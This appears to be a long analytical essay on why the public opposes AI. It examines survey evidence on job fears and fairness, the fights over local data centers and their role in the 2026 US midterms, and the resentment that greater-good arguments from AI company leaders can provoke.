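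Fear for one's own job explains less opposition to AI than we might expect. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support for regulating AI was strong in seven countries and didn't vary by occupation. If people were mainly protecting their own incomes, translators should want more regulation than plumbers. This is weak evidence, because a person can want AI regulated without opposing it. But other surveys have reproduced Pew's finding that people worry more about society than about themselves. *What is Work For?* (2026) found this among British and American workers. Clearer Thinking, which studies psychology through online surveys, found it in a small sample, though the gap was only half a point on a zero-to-five scale.

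*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports the best attempt to separate worry about oneself from worry about others. In July 2023 the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age Britons who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

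People in the ChatGPT group were no more afraid of losing their jobs. They thought AI was better for themselves and for society, and they were less likely to want the government to limit it. Yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that seeing what ChatGPT could do made people think of others it might displace. They proposed this explanation after their original predictions, that users would fear for their jobs and turn against AI, had failed. It is plausible, but it needs another experiment to test it.

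If the explanation is right, it weakens the claim that people oppose AI because they think its costs and benefits are shared unfairly. These people worried more about those who would lose out and wanted the state to help them, but they opposed AI less. People who believe AI will hurt some workers may demand a better safety net without opposing AI itself.

Haslberger and colleagues review earlier experiments on automation, which had mixed results. In one, Gallego and colleagues found that telling people about the risks technology posed to jobs raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating those who lost out. In others, Zhang found that such information changed people's beliefs about automation but not the policies they wanted.

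People can also learn that the rich have a larger or smaller share of income without finding the country any more or less fair. *On the relationship of perceived inequality and policy preferences* reports an American experiment, not about AI, in which beliefs about how much the top and bottom earners receive had no detectable effect on views of fairness or support for redistribution. The estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. So when a survey finds that people expect AI to widen inequality, we can't assume they find this unfair or oppose AI because of it.

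Blue Rose came nearer to testing fairness as a motive when it measured how different messages about AI changed support for candidates for governor. A promise that humans would oversee high-stakes decisions raised support by 1.9 points. Two messages attacking tech companies for shifting the costs of data centers onto the public raised it by only 0.6 points each, and Blue Rose concluded that abstract ideas like fairness and corruption work less well. That conclusion is shaky, partly because one of the two messages also attacked Trump, which is unlikely to have appealed to his voters. Another complaint about unfairness, that AI systems copy artists' work without consent or pay, raised support by 1.3 points. It may have worked better because people could picture who had been wronged.

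Blue Rose also gave people pairs of worries about data centers and asked which concerned them more. People chose "They benefit large tech companies more than the surrounding community" in 53% of its pairings. They chose the worry that officials often approve data centers without meaningful input from residents in 58%, and higher utility bills for nearby families in 64%. People seem to mind paying, and having no say, somewhat more than they mind a company getting rich. Simple envy of the companies is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a family that resents a higher bill may be objecting to the cost itself or to the injustice of paying it for someone else's benefit.

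Longstanding attitudes are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a survey of 1,330 American adults in May 2024, found that concern about AI was associated with people's trust in science, their experience of tools like ChatGPT, and whether they thought innovators should hold back until they understand the side effects. Someone who is cautious about innovation would worry about AI even if everyone shared equally in its benefits. A study that doesn't account for this caution may therefore attribute some of its effect to views about fairness.

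Some existing questionnaires combine suspicion about who benefits from technology with general discomfort about it. Palm and colleagues describe a scale of "techno-skepticism", which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found to be a strong predictor of people's support for using AI. One of its statements is that new technologies are more about making profits than improving people's lives, and another is "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies". Someone could agree with the second without ever having thought about profits. The combined score predicts support well but doesn't show which attitude is responsible.

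These studies can separate some of the motives for opposing AI. The British experiment distinguishes fear for one's own job from concern for others, and the conjoint experiment shows that the source of a loss matters as well as its size. However, none of them measured whether people thought the gains were divided fairly and then changed that judgement while holding everything else constant. It is plausible that many people believe AI's costs and benefits are shared unfairly, but whether this is why they oppose AI is mostly untested.

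### What has happened to jobs

Knowing how accurate people's expectations are would help us interpret them. Good evidence supports the belief that companies gain from AI. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a research review from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that field experiments and randomised trials find large productivity gains from generative AI in particular tasks and firms. Both the Substituters and the Complementers would predict these gains, though higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher profits.

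The evidence on workers is less settled, and three studies from 2026 disagree. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that US employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but detected no fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

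The American and French results are compatible. A company that keeps its current staff but stops recruiting graduates will employ fewer young people long before its total headcount falls much. The Canadian study is harder to reconcile with these results because it found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak job market affected young Canadians more than AI did. Canadian employers may have adopted AI more slowly, or AI may explain less of the American gap than it seems to.

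Beliefs about AI don't follow these national differences. Borwein and colleagues found Substituters to be more common in Canada than in the United States, although the evidence of lost jobs is weakest in Canada. In November 2025, Angus Reid Institute's *Artificial intelligence, real concerns* (2025) reported that the vast majority of Canadians were concerned about AI's effects on job loss and inequality. Most of them can't have been reacting to losses that Canada's statistics agency struggled to find a year later, so they were presumably going by what they had read or by what had happened with earlier technologies.

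In the United States, the losses are concentrated among people in their early twenties, who were among the more hopeful groups in 2023. Complementers were then more likely to be young, urban and university-educated, while Substituters were more likely to be middle-aged and rural. Since 2023, concern has risen among the under-30s and fallen among people aged 50 to 64, as we would expect if people turn against AI when it starts to harm them. A graduate who can't find a first job may be angry without blaming elites, but she may well come to blame them if she thinks the company is keeping the salary it would have paid her.

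## How did data centers turn distrust of AI into votes?

A graduate who blames AI for her failed job search has almost nothing to vote on, since elections don't decide whether OpenAI releases its next model. A data center is easier to fight because it needs approval. The developer often needs a local council to rezone the land, so residents can crowd the hearing, vote out the councillors or, in some states, collect signatures to force a public vote. In November 2026, dozens of local ballots included questions about data centers, and nearly every vote went against them.

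### Why a building became the target

People who live near a data center bear many of its burdens, while its benefits go to computer users everywhere. Suppose a data center saves ten million office workers $1 a year each and costs a thousand neighbors $2,000 a year each. The country gains a net $8 million a year, but only the neighbors have enough at stake to have much reason to attend a public hearing about it.

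A developer wanted to build a $3.6 billion data center on 133 acres of industrial land in Lordstown, a village in northeast Ohio. According to *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025), it would employ 1,600 people at the peak of construction but only 120 permanently. The region had lost 40% of its manufacturing jobs in two decades, and the new jobs would pay more than $84 an hour on average. Even so, the council president saw no advantage in tying up so much land for 120 jobs, and a 78-year-old retiree told the council that he couldn't afford a bigger electricity or water bill. Neither complaint was about AI or required a belief in a corrupt elite. The mayor said that four council elections in November 2025 had hinged on whether the candidates opposed such projects.

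The benefits of data centers are hard to appreciate partly because people already have them. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that some people in his focus groups were unmoved when they heard that data centers power GPS and Netflix. They replied that those services already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more data centers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Their question is reasonable, because much of what new data centers add is AI that they haven't used yet and may not want.

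Opposition to data centers grows as they get closer to home. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. The 25-point rise in opposition from the national to the town level presumably reflects local problems such as noise and traffic. The 40% who opposed data centers nationally must have had some other objection, possibly distrust of AI.

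Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, according to a Gallup poll conducted in early March 2026 and published in May. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports that 48% were strongly opposed and 27% in favour, and that people objected far less to a nuclear power plant. Opposition seems to have grown quickly. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025), though that was a different poll and question. In Annenberg's polling, cited by PBS, opposition rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% that summer.

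Most of these people probably had no data center nearby. *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (Climate Power, 2026) includes Blue Rose polling from the previous winter, in which 43% of Americans had heard nothing at all about data centers being built in their own community and only 9% had heard a lot. Many opponents were therefore judging data centers they had seen on the news, and the costs they expected mattered more than any they had paid so far.

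### How a data center can raise a household's bill

American utilities charge customers for what they spend on the grid, usually at rates that state regulators approve. For example, a utility's grid might cost $400 million a year, with its 500,000 households paying 60% of this, or $40 a month each, and businesses paying the rest. If the utility then spent $1.5 billion on new lines and substations to connect a data center, repayments and a return for investors might add $150 million a year, bringing the total to $550 million.

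The data center will take a fifth of the power, so regulators charge it a fifth of the total, or $110 million. Everyone else must now cover the other $440 million, $40 million more than before. The households still pay 60% of that, or $44 a month each. Their bills rose by $4 because the data center adds $150 million to the cost of the grid but pays only $110 million towards it.

The result changes if the upgrade is cheaper, if regulators charge the data center differently, or if it never opens.

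| Case | Added grid cost per year | Data center pays per year | Monthly grid charge per household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No data center | $0 | $0 | $40 |
| Expensive upgrade, shared by use | $150 million | $110 million | $44 |
| Cheap upgrade, shared by use | $50 million | $90 million | $36 |
| Expensive upgrade, data center pays for all of it | $150 million | $150 million | $40 |
| Expensive upgrade, data center never opens | $150 million | $0 | $55 |

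If the grid needs only a cheap upgrade, a data center lowers everyone else's bills because it helps pay for the existing grid. Households fare worst if the utility builds everything and the data center then leaves. A contract requiring the data center to pay a minimum amount, whether or not it uses the power, would protect them.

The table leaves out the price of the electricity itself. If demand from data centers grows faster than companies can build power stations, wholesale prices can rise across a region, so that families far from any data center pay more.

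A few dollars a month may not be enough to turn people against a project. E&E News reports a poll in which support for a local data center halved when people imagined an extra $10 on their monthly bill. At $25, 48% of those who had been open to a data center said they would oppose it. By this standard, many people would tolerate the $4 rise but not the $15 one. But voters don't see a table like this one, and they tend to expect higher bills. Lundry cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters thought a new local data center would raise their electricity bill.

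Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, sponsored a bill to keep consumers and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers require. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the bill failed to pass and Husted lost his seat.

### Tax breaks, secrecy and approval

Officials are easier to blame for a tax break than for higher utility bills, because they choose to grant the tax break. Many states exempt data centers from sales tax on their equipment. At Ohio's state rate of 5.75%, the exemption on $1 billion of servers is worth $57.5 million, or almost $480,000 for each permanent job at a site with 120 staff. Defenders reply that the state would collect nothing if the company built elsewhere. Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, intervened in 2025 to preserve the exemption and told Bloomberg that data centers bring other businesses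 and jobs to the state.

Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who beat Husted, built an ad around the tax break. Newsweek quotes him saying Husted gave away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told the magazine that voters felt data center builders had "worked the system" to raise voters' cost of living and get money for it too. That complaint comes close to populism in Mudde's sense, because it accuses the builders of corruption as well as of raising bills.

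Secrecy makes this suspicion more plausible. Developers often ask local officials to sign agreements not to name the company or discuss the project while it buys land, because sellers would ask for a higher price if they knew the buyer was a technology giant. This is an ordinary commercial motive, but it means residents may first hear of a project after officials have spent months negotiating it.

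In Festus, Missouri, a city of 12,000 people, a $6 billion data center project set off a local fight. A Republican county candidate who criticised how officials had communicated about the project beat several rivals who had taken no recorded position, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. In Saline Township, Michigan, four of the five board members rejected a $7 billion plan from OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital in September 2025 (Lord, 2026, *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach*), but Fortune reported that construction began weeks later. Cases like this may explain why Blue Rose found that voters expect companies to build data centers whatever the community wants (Climate Power, 2026, *POLLING MEMO*).

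One survey suggests that having no say bothered voters about as much as the data centers themselves. TrueDot.ai polled 1,952 registered voters on October 29 in a survey paid for by OpenAI. Lundry reports that 28% said their vote was affected by a feeling that "politicians aren't listening", while 23% cited the data centers. The complaint about politicians could be about anything from grocery prices to the war in Iran, so it is only weak evidence that voters thought data center approvals were unfair.

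### Candidates, elites and money

Politicians seem mostly to have followed the public on this issue. Less than a year before the election, state leaders of both parties were offering incentives to compete for data centers. By August, Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida were changing course because polls showed that voters hated the buildings, according to *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found candidates in both parties running ads that portrayed their opponents as indifferent to local concerns.

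Democrats usually attacked companies and the officials who helped them. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Paige Cognetti, who ran for Congress in Pennsylvania, compared data centers to earlier industries that had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews nicknamed the Republican senator Darlene Graham "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as Trump's puppet. After the election, *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) described the result as voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs".

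On the right, Steve Bannon talked more about the technology than the data centers. He told his podcast audience that AI's makers want workers' productivity until they have robots, and "then they'll toss you aside like trash". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, worried about electricity rates. The left and right thus had much the same enemy, but Democrats could also tie that enemy to President Trump, the industry's most prominent defender. He wrote in August that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

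Candidates didn't divide neatly by party over data centers. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent took the anti-data-center side and attacked him. Crowley later supported one. In Texas, the Republican governor Greg Abbott grew more sceptical of data centers as the election approached and ordered a pause in approvals. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to halt them.

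The AI industry also spent heavily, mainly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs whose backers include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Mills reports that it announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025 and then supported candidates from both parties. Advocates of stricter AI rules had money too. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both figures are opening commitments, so they don't show how much each side had spent by November.

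*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. Graham received $4.5 million in AI industry money and lost, although many Republicans who received none also lost.

Ads about data centers cost much more than these commitments. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centers, according to data from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact cited in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, so they must have spent at least $285 million. Newsweek says that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent only $140 million against data centers. Perhaps many of the Democratic ads mentioned data centers only in passing, or Newsweek used a narrower or earlier count. The ads may have given voters some of the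 opinions that pollsters then recorded.

A few people turned to violence that spring. Besides the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### What voters did in November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress and took governorships from Republicans in Texas (Hinojosa), Ohio (Amy Acton), Georgia (Keisha Lance Bottoms), Nevada and Iowa. ABC News reports that these candidates ran on hard-line positions on data centers. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, called his promise to fight data centers critical to his victory, because ranchers everywhere feared for their water.

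NBC's exit poll found that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, and 56% called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. CBS also found 76% opposed, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. The two networks have shared an exit poll in past elections, so their matching figures may come from the same interviews. The separate AP Voter Poll found about three-quarters opposed.

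The local ballots were even more one-sided. The day after the election, Reason, a libertarian magazine, counted 41 measures and reported that the side against data centers had won all but two. After officials counted more votes, the tally was 40 of 41. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported them. Lundry, who built his own tracker, counts 47 measures, 46 of which went against data centers. His total probably differs because he groups or selects measures differently. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio.

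People opposed data centers whether that meant voting yes to a restriction or no to construction, so the results can't be explained by a habit of voting yes, or of voting no when in doubt. Lundry's averages show, though, that the margins depended on what the question was about.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
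| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about process that never mentions data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required large data centers to post a bond before seeking a tax break, and 87% of voters supported it. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where only 430 people voted and about three-quarters of them rejected a proposal to require a public hearing and an outside review before large industrial projects are approved.

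The five measures that set process rules averaged barely more than half the vote. They should have been more popular if people mainly wanted a say in these decisions. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, adopting zoning was the only way for residents to gain influence over a planned data center, and 53% voted for it. Perhaps people care more about stopping the building than about how the decision is made. But the measures also covered other developments, and many rural voters dislike zoning because it restricts what they can do with their own land. Some may have wanted a hearing on the data center but not on other projects, such as a neighbour's barn.

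The vote in Wilmington, Ohio, suggests that some voters wanted more than to stop a particular data center. In February 2026 the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to challenge the decision. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning. They may have wanted to keep out future developers or to rebuke the council.

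The local results overstate national opposition to data centers. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organised, and all 47 together drew only about 260,000 votes. But opposition was also strong in places that held no vote. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers.

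### How many votes did data centers change?

Opposition this broad could still have changed few votes, and polls differ widely on how much it mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. In NBC's October poll, 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. TrueDot also found that 3% put data centers first in deciding their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues, and AI came last in Cygnal's post-election poll, at 1%. Before the election, Blue Rose had ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance, though it was rising faster than any other.

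As in the polls before the election, much of the difference depends on whether people could choose several issues or only one. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. The war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) also ranked well ahead of data centers. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that when people had to choose the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy.

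TrueDot tested the effect of question wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked half of the voters how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% of all voters said data centers had influenced them. The 24-point difference must come almost entirely from the question. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but random assignment makes this part of the survey hard to bias. The result suggests that the exit polls' direct question overstated the effect. Even the 33% may be too high, since voters often can't tell what influenced them.

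The party breakdown doesn't show that data centers won votes for Democrats either. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that opposition to data centers benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents voted for them. But we would expect this even if nobody had changed their vote. If Democrats and Republicans each made up 40% of the electorate and independents 20%, CBS's figures for each group would put overall opposition at about 75%, close to the poll's 76%. If every partisan then stayed loyal and the independents split evenly, 57% of opponents would vote Democratic. In fact, most Republicans who opposed data centers still voted Republican, which suggests that they cared more about something else.

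Democrats may still have gained a reputation on the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Hart Research found them 21 points ahead on data centers among voters in battleground areas. In September, Americans had trusted the two parties almost equally on AI. Climate Power, which publicised the Hart poll, campaigns against pollution from data centers and so had reason to want this result. But the two findings are compatible, because voters could credit Democrats with opposing data centers while doubting that either party knew what to do about AI.

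Data centers may even have been a poor subject for Democratic ads. Reason reports that Democrats who led with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't, and that campaign operatives in both parties told the New York Post before the election that the message was performing badly. The claim about results rests on a post on X, and the comparison is fair only if the candidates were in otherwise similar races. A Democrat in a conservative district might choose data centers because her party's other themes are unpopular there, and then lose for the same reason.

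Christian Britschgi, who wrote the Reason article, offers another explanation. If every candidate has turned against data centers, no candidate can gain much by attacking them. The issue would have changed what candidates promised, but its influence would barely show in the results. The winners' positions fit this account. ABC News reports that 32 of the 34 declared winners in governors' races supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. So the industry could have lost a lot politically even if data centers changed few votes between the parties.

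Newsweek's evidence that voters punished AI's supporters is weak. The magazine scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI Skeptic) to 5 (AI Booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. But Democrats won almost every competitive race, and Republicans were much more favourable to data centers, averaging 3.64 on that subject against the Democrats' 1.97. If 85% of House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 boosters among any 15 Republican losers, even if AI had no effect on the vote. To test for an effect, Newsweek would need to compare the losers with Republicans who survived equally close races.

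Newsweek's Senate figure is also wrong as stated. It says that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The percentage would be right if it included Graham, whom the article mentions next as the biggest recipient of donations from AI supporters, though taking AI money is different from having a record of supporting AI.

### Bills, quality of life or AI?

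Lundry concludes that this election was about affordability, and that data centers were the one cause of higher costs that people could see and vote against. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills. Harm from AI and strain on the grid each got 15%, and water use got 13%. On these figures, worries about AI itself account for some of the opposition, but much less than everything else combined.

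A study from Harvard's Salata Institute casts doubt on the importance of electricity bills. People who expected higher prices were more likely to oppose data centers, but the estimated relationship weakened by about half when the researchers also accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and community quality of life. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. This would happen if people who expect a data center to ruin their town also expect it to raise their bills. An analysis of bills alone would then attribute to bills some of the opposition that comes from concern about the town.

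But "quality of life" is so broad that it may partly restate the opposition it is supposed to explain. A resident who distrusts AI companies and doesn't want a data center nearby will probably say it would make her town a worse place to live. Some of Buchanan's participants called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some apparently wondered whether they would expand surveillance. These sound more like objections to AI and its owners than to the physical buildings.

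Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the same Newsweek event that broad anxieties about AI had influenced how people saw data centers, but he warned against dismissing their worries about water and bills as irrational. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. Young union members in Michigan, he said, feared that AI would eliminate the careers they were training for. Voting against a data center would do little to save those careers, but it gave people a chance to make a decision about AI.

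## Why might a greater-good argument cause resentment?

The young union members in Michigan who feared for their future careers could have got that fear from the people building AI. Leaders of the biggest AI companies have promised that AI will benefit everyone and predicted that it will eliminate a great many jobs. A worker who hears both may conclude that these leaders consider her job worth sacrificing for other people's gain.

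### What the promoters promise

OpenAI says in its charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company is therefore promising to benefit everyone with systems that, by definition, do most paid work better than people.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He conceded that there would be "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", but argued that the world would be getting richer so quickly that it could consider policies it never could before. He didn't say which policies, beyond making AI cheap and widely available. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects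 the next few years to bring "a painful adjustment", though he doesn't think the damage to jobs will last.

A year later OpenAI paid more attention to who would benefit. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compared AI to electricity reaching rural America in the 1920s and acknowledged that electricity's benefits had spread unevenly. They want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity, which is weaker than promising them a share.

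Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, has been more specific about both the gains and the losses. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He thought this might eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He was less confident that AI could reduce inequality.

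Amodei's second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is much darker. In it, he repeats his estimate that the economy could grow by 10–20% a year and his 2025 warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He worries that people of lower intellectual ability could become an unemployed or badly paid "underclass" while a few personal fortunes reach trillions of dollars.

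The US government promises a benefit to the nation rather than to humanity. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes a race for "global dominance" and says that winning it will bring Americans "a new era of human flourishing". It compares America's stagnant energy capacity with China's rapidly growing grid. The plan includes a section on helping workers, but its argument for moving quickly rests on the race. According to Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025), the plan in effect lets the industry go as fast as it wants.

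Not all of this is greater-good framing, which leaves out who gains and who loses. Amodei's second essay names the likely losers and proposes taxing the winners, whereas OpenAI's mission statement, quoted alone, mentions neither. However, few people read long essays by chief executives. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports Amodei's complaint that social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is. Many people may therefore have heard about the lost jobs but not about the cures or the tax.

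### Winners who could pay

Economists have a standard way to defend a change that hurts some people. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed calling a change an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay them anything. Under an older and stricter test, named after Vilfredo Pareto, a change is an improvement only if someone gains and nobody loses.

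In his first essay, Amodei looks forward to an outcome "where everyone is better off", which would pass Pareto's test. The economy he describes in the second would pass only the Kaldor-Hicks test, unless governments made the winners share their gains.

In a hypothetical town, 100 people each earn $50,000 a year. When AI arrives, ten of them own it or know how to run it, and their incomes rise to $250,000. Another 70 do work that AI can also do, so their pay falls to $35,000. The other 20 still earn $50,000.

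| Group | People | Income before AI | Income after AI | Income after AI with full compensation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners and AI specialists | 10 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $145,000 |
| Workers who compete with AI | 70 | $50,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Everyone else | 20 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Whole town | 100 | $5 million | $5.95 million | $5.95 million |

The town's total income has risen by 19%, but 70% of its people are poorer. Together, the winners gained $2 million and the losers lost $1.05 million, so the winners could repay every loser and keep $950,000. The change therefore passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, even if the winners repay no one.

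*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) analyses a future in which more and more income comes from machines while human labour loses value. A politician in that future could truthfully tell an audience that AI had made their country richer, even though most of them had less money than before.

Critics object that a change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that if the winners do pay, we don't need the test, because nobody is worse off and Pareto's test is enough. If they don't pay, it is hard to see why the losers, such as a laid-off bookkeeper who can't pay her rent, should call the change an improvement.

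Hicks reasonably defended such changes by arguing that a country makes many of them and different people lose each time, so nearly everyone gains in the long run. This argument works well for new roads and cheaper imports, but less well for AI if Amodei is right that AI can replace human labour in general, because a bookkeeper who retrains might lose her next job to AI too.

In a democracy, the 70 losers could also vote to make the winners pay. Fully compensating the losers would take a tax of a little over half the winners' gains. Amodei supports progressive taxation, and he warns billionaires that if they don't back a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". But he argues that ordinary people have political power partly because the economy needs them, and that they could lose this power if AI did their work. If so, the people who most needed compensation would become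 less able to demand it.

Even with full compensation, the 70 workers would only be back where they started, while the ten winners would have nearly tripled their incomes. This outcome would pass Pareto's test, but people who care about distributive fairness could still object. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), which consulted organisations representing over seven million Americans before reporting to OpenAI, found enthusiasm for the company's mission, but also found people asking how that mission would work in a world where "all" too often ends up meaning "some".

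### The speaker stands to profit

People may doubt a promise from someone who will get rich if they believe it. ITPro's *I think most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be* points out that Amodei's first essay and another AI company's optimistic essay both appeared while the companies were looking for funding. A columnist wrote in Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future.

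The leaders' later statements haven't helped. Ma reports that both Amodei and Altman toned down their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a suspicious reader will notice the timing. The New Republic describes a similar conflict in April 2026, when OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give all Americans a share in AI's growth while backing an Illinois bill to shield the company from liability for large-scale harms.

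In 2024, Amodei said he had avoided talking about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". Companies that promoted genetically modified crops as a way to feed the world had faced the same suspicion.

If doubt about motives causes the resentment, a greater-good argument should cause less of it when the speaker has nothing to gain, as with a hospital doctor. It should also help if the speaker gives up the profit. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, so telling people about the pledge should make them less hostile, unless they see it as another sales pitch.

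People should also be readier to believe leaders who speak against their own interests, as AI executives may seem to do when they warn of job losses. This could help explain why 71% of Americans in Pew's June survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades and only 5% expected more, according to *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026). But people may have reached this view without help from chief executives. It also isn't clear that a warning about jobs goes against an AI company's interests, since firms will want to buy software that can replace half of their junior staff.

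### The listener is the acceptable sacrifice

A listener can believe that AI will bring cures and still resent the argument because she expects to be worse off herself. The speaker's motives hardly matter in this case, so a doctor with no shares in AI would annoy her just as much. Her resentment should depend on how much she expects to lose, so guaranteeing her income should reduce it, but promising even faster growth for the country should not.

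The most relevant evidence comes from *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto, Crockett and colleagues, 2021), an experiment run in late 2020 with 23,929 people in 22 countries. Participants read about a leader who had taken a side in a dilemma about the COVID-19 pandemic, then rated how trustworthy the leader was and how likely they would be to trust the leader's advice on other issues.

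Three of the dilemmas were about harming some people to help more. Leaders had to decide whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first, whether to consider reopening the economy despite the risk of more deaths, and whether to make everyone carry a tracing device. One leader defended the devices by saying "sometimes you have to sacrifice the right to privacy for the greater good".

The other two dilemmas were about whether to treat everyone's interests equally. Leaders could send medicine and protective equipment wherever in the world they would do the most good, or they could look after their own citizens first.

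| Type of dilemma | Trust in the leader who wanted the most good overall (1–7) | Trust in the leader who disagreed (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harming some people to help more | 3.35 | 4.95 |
| Helping everyone equally or citizens first | 4.51 | 3.98 |

People had less trust in leaders who were willing to harm some people to benefit a greater number, and more trust in leaders who cared about everyone equally. The researchers adjusted for participants' own opinions about each policy, so people weren't simply trusting leaders who agreed with them.

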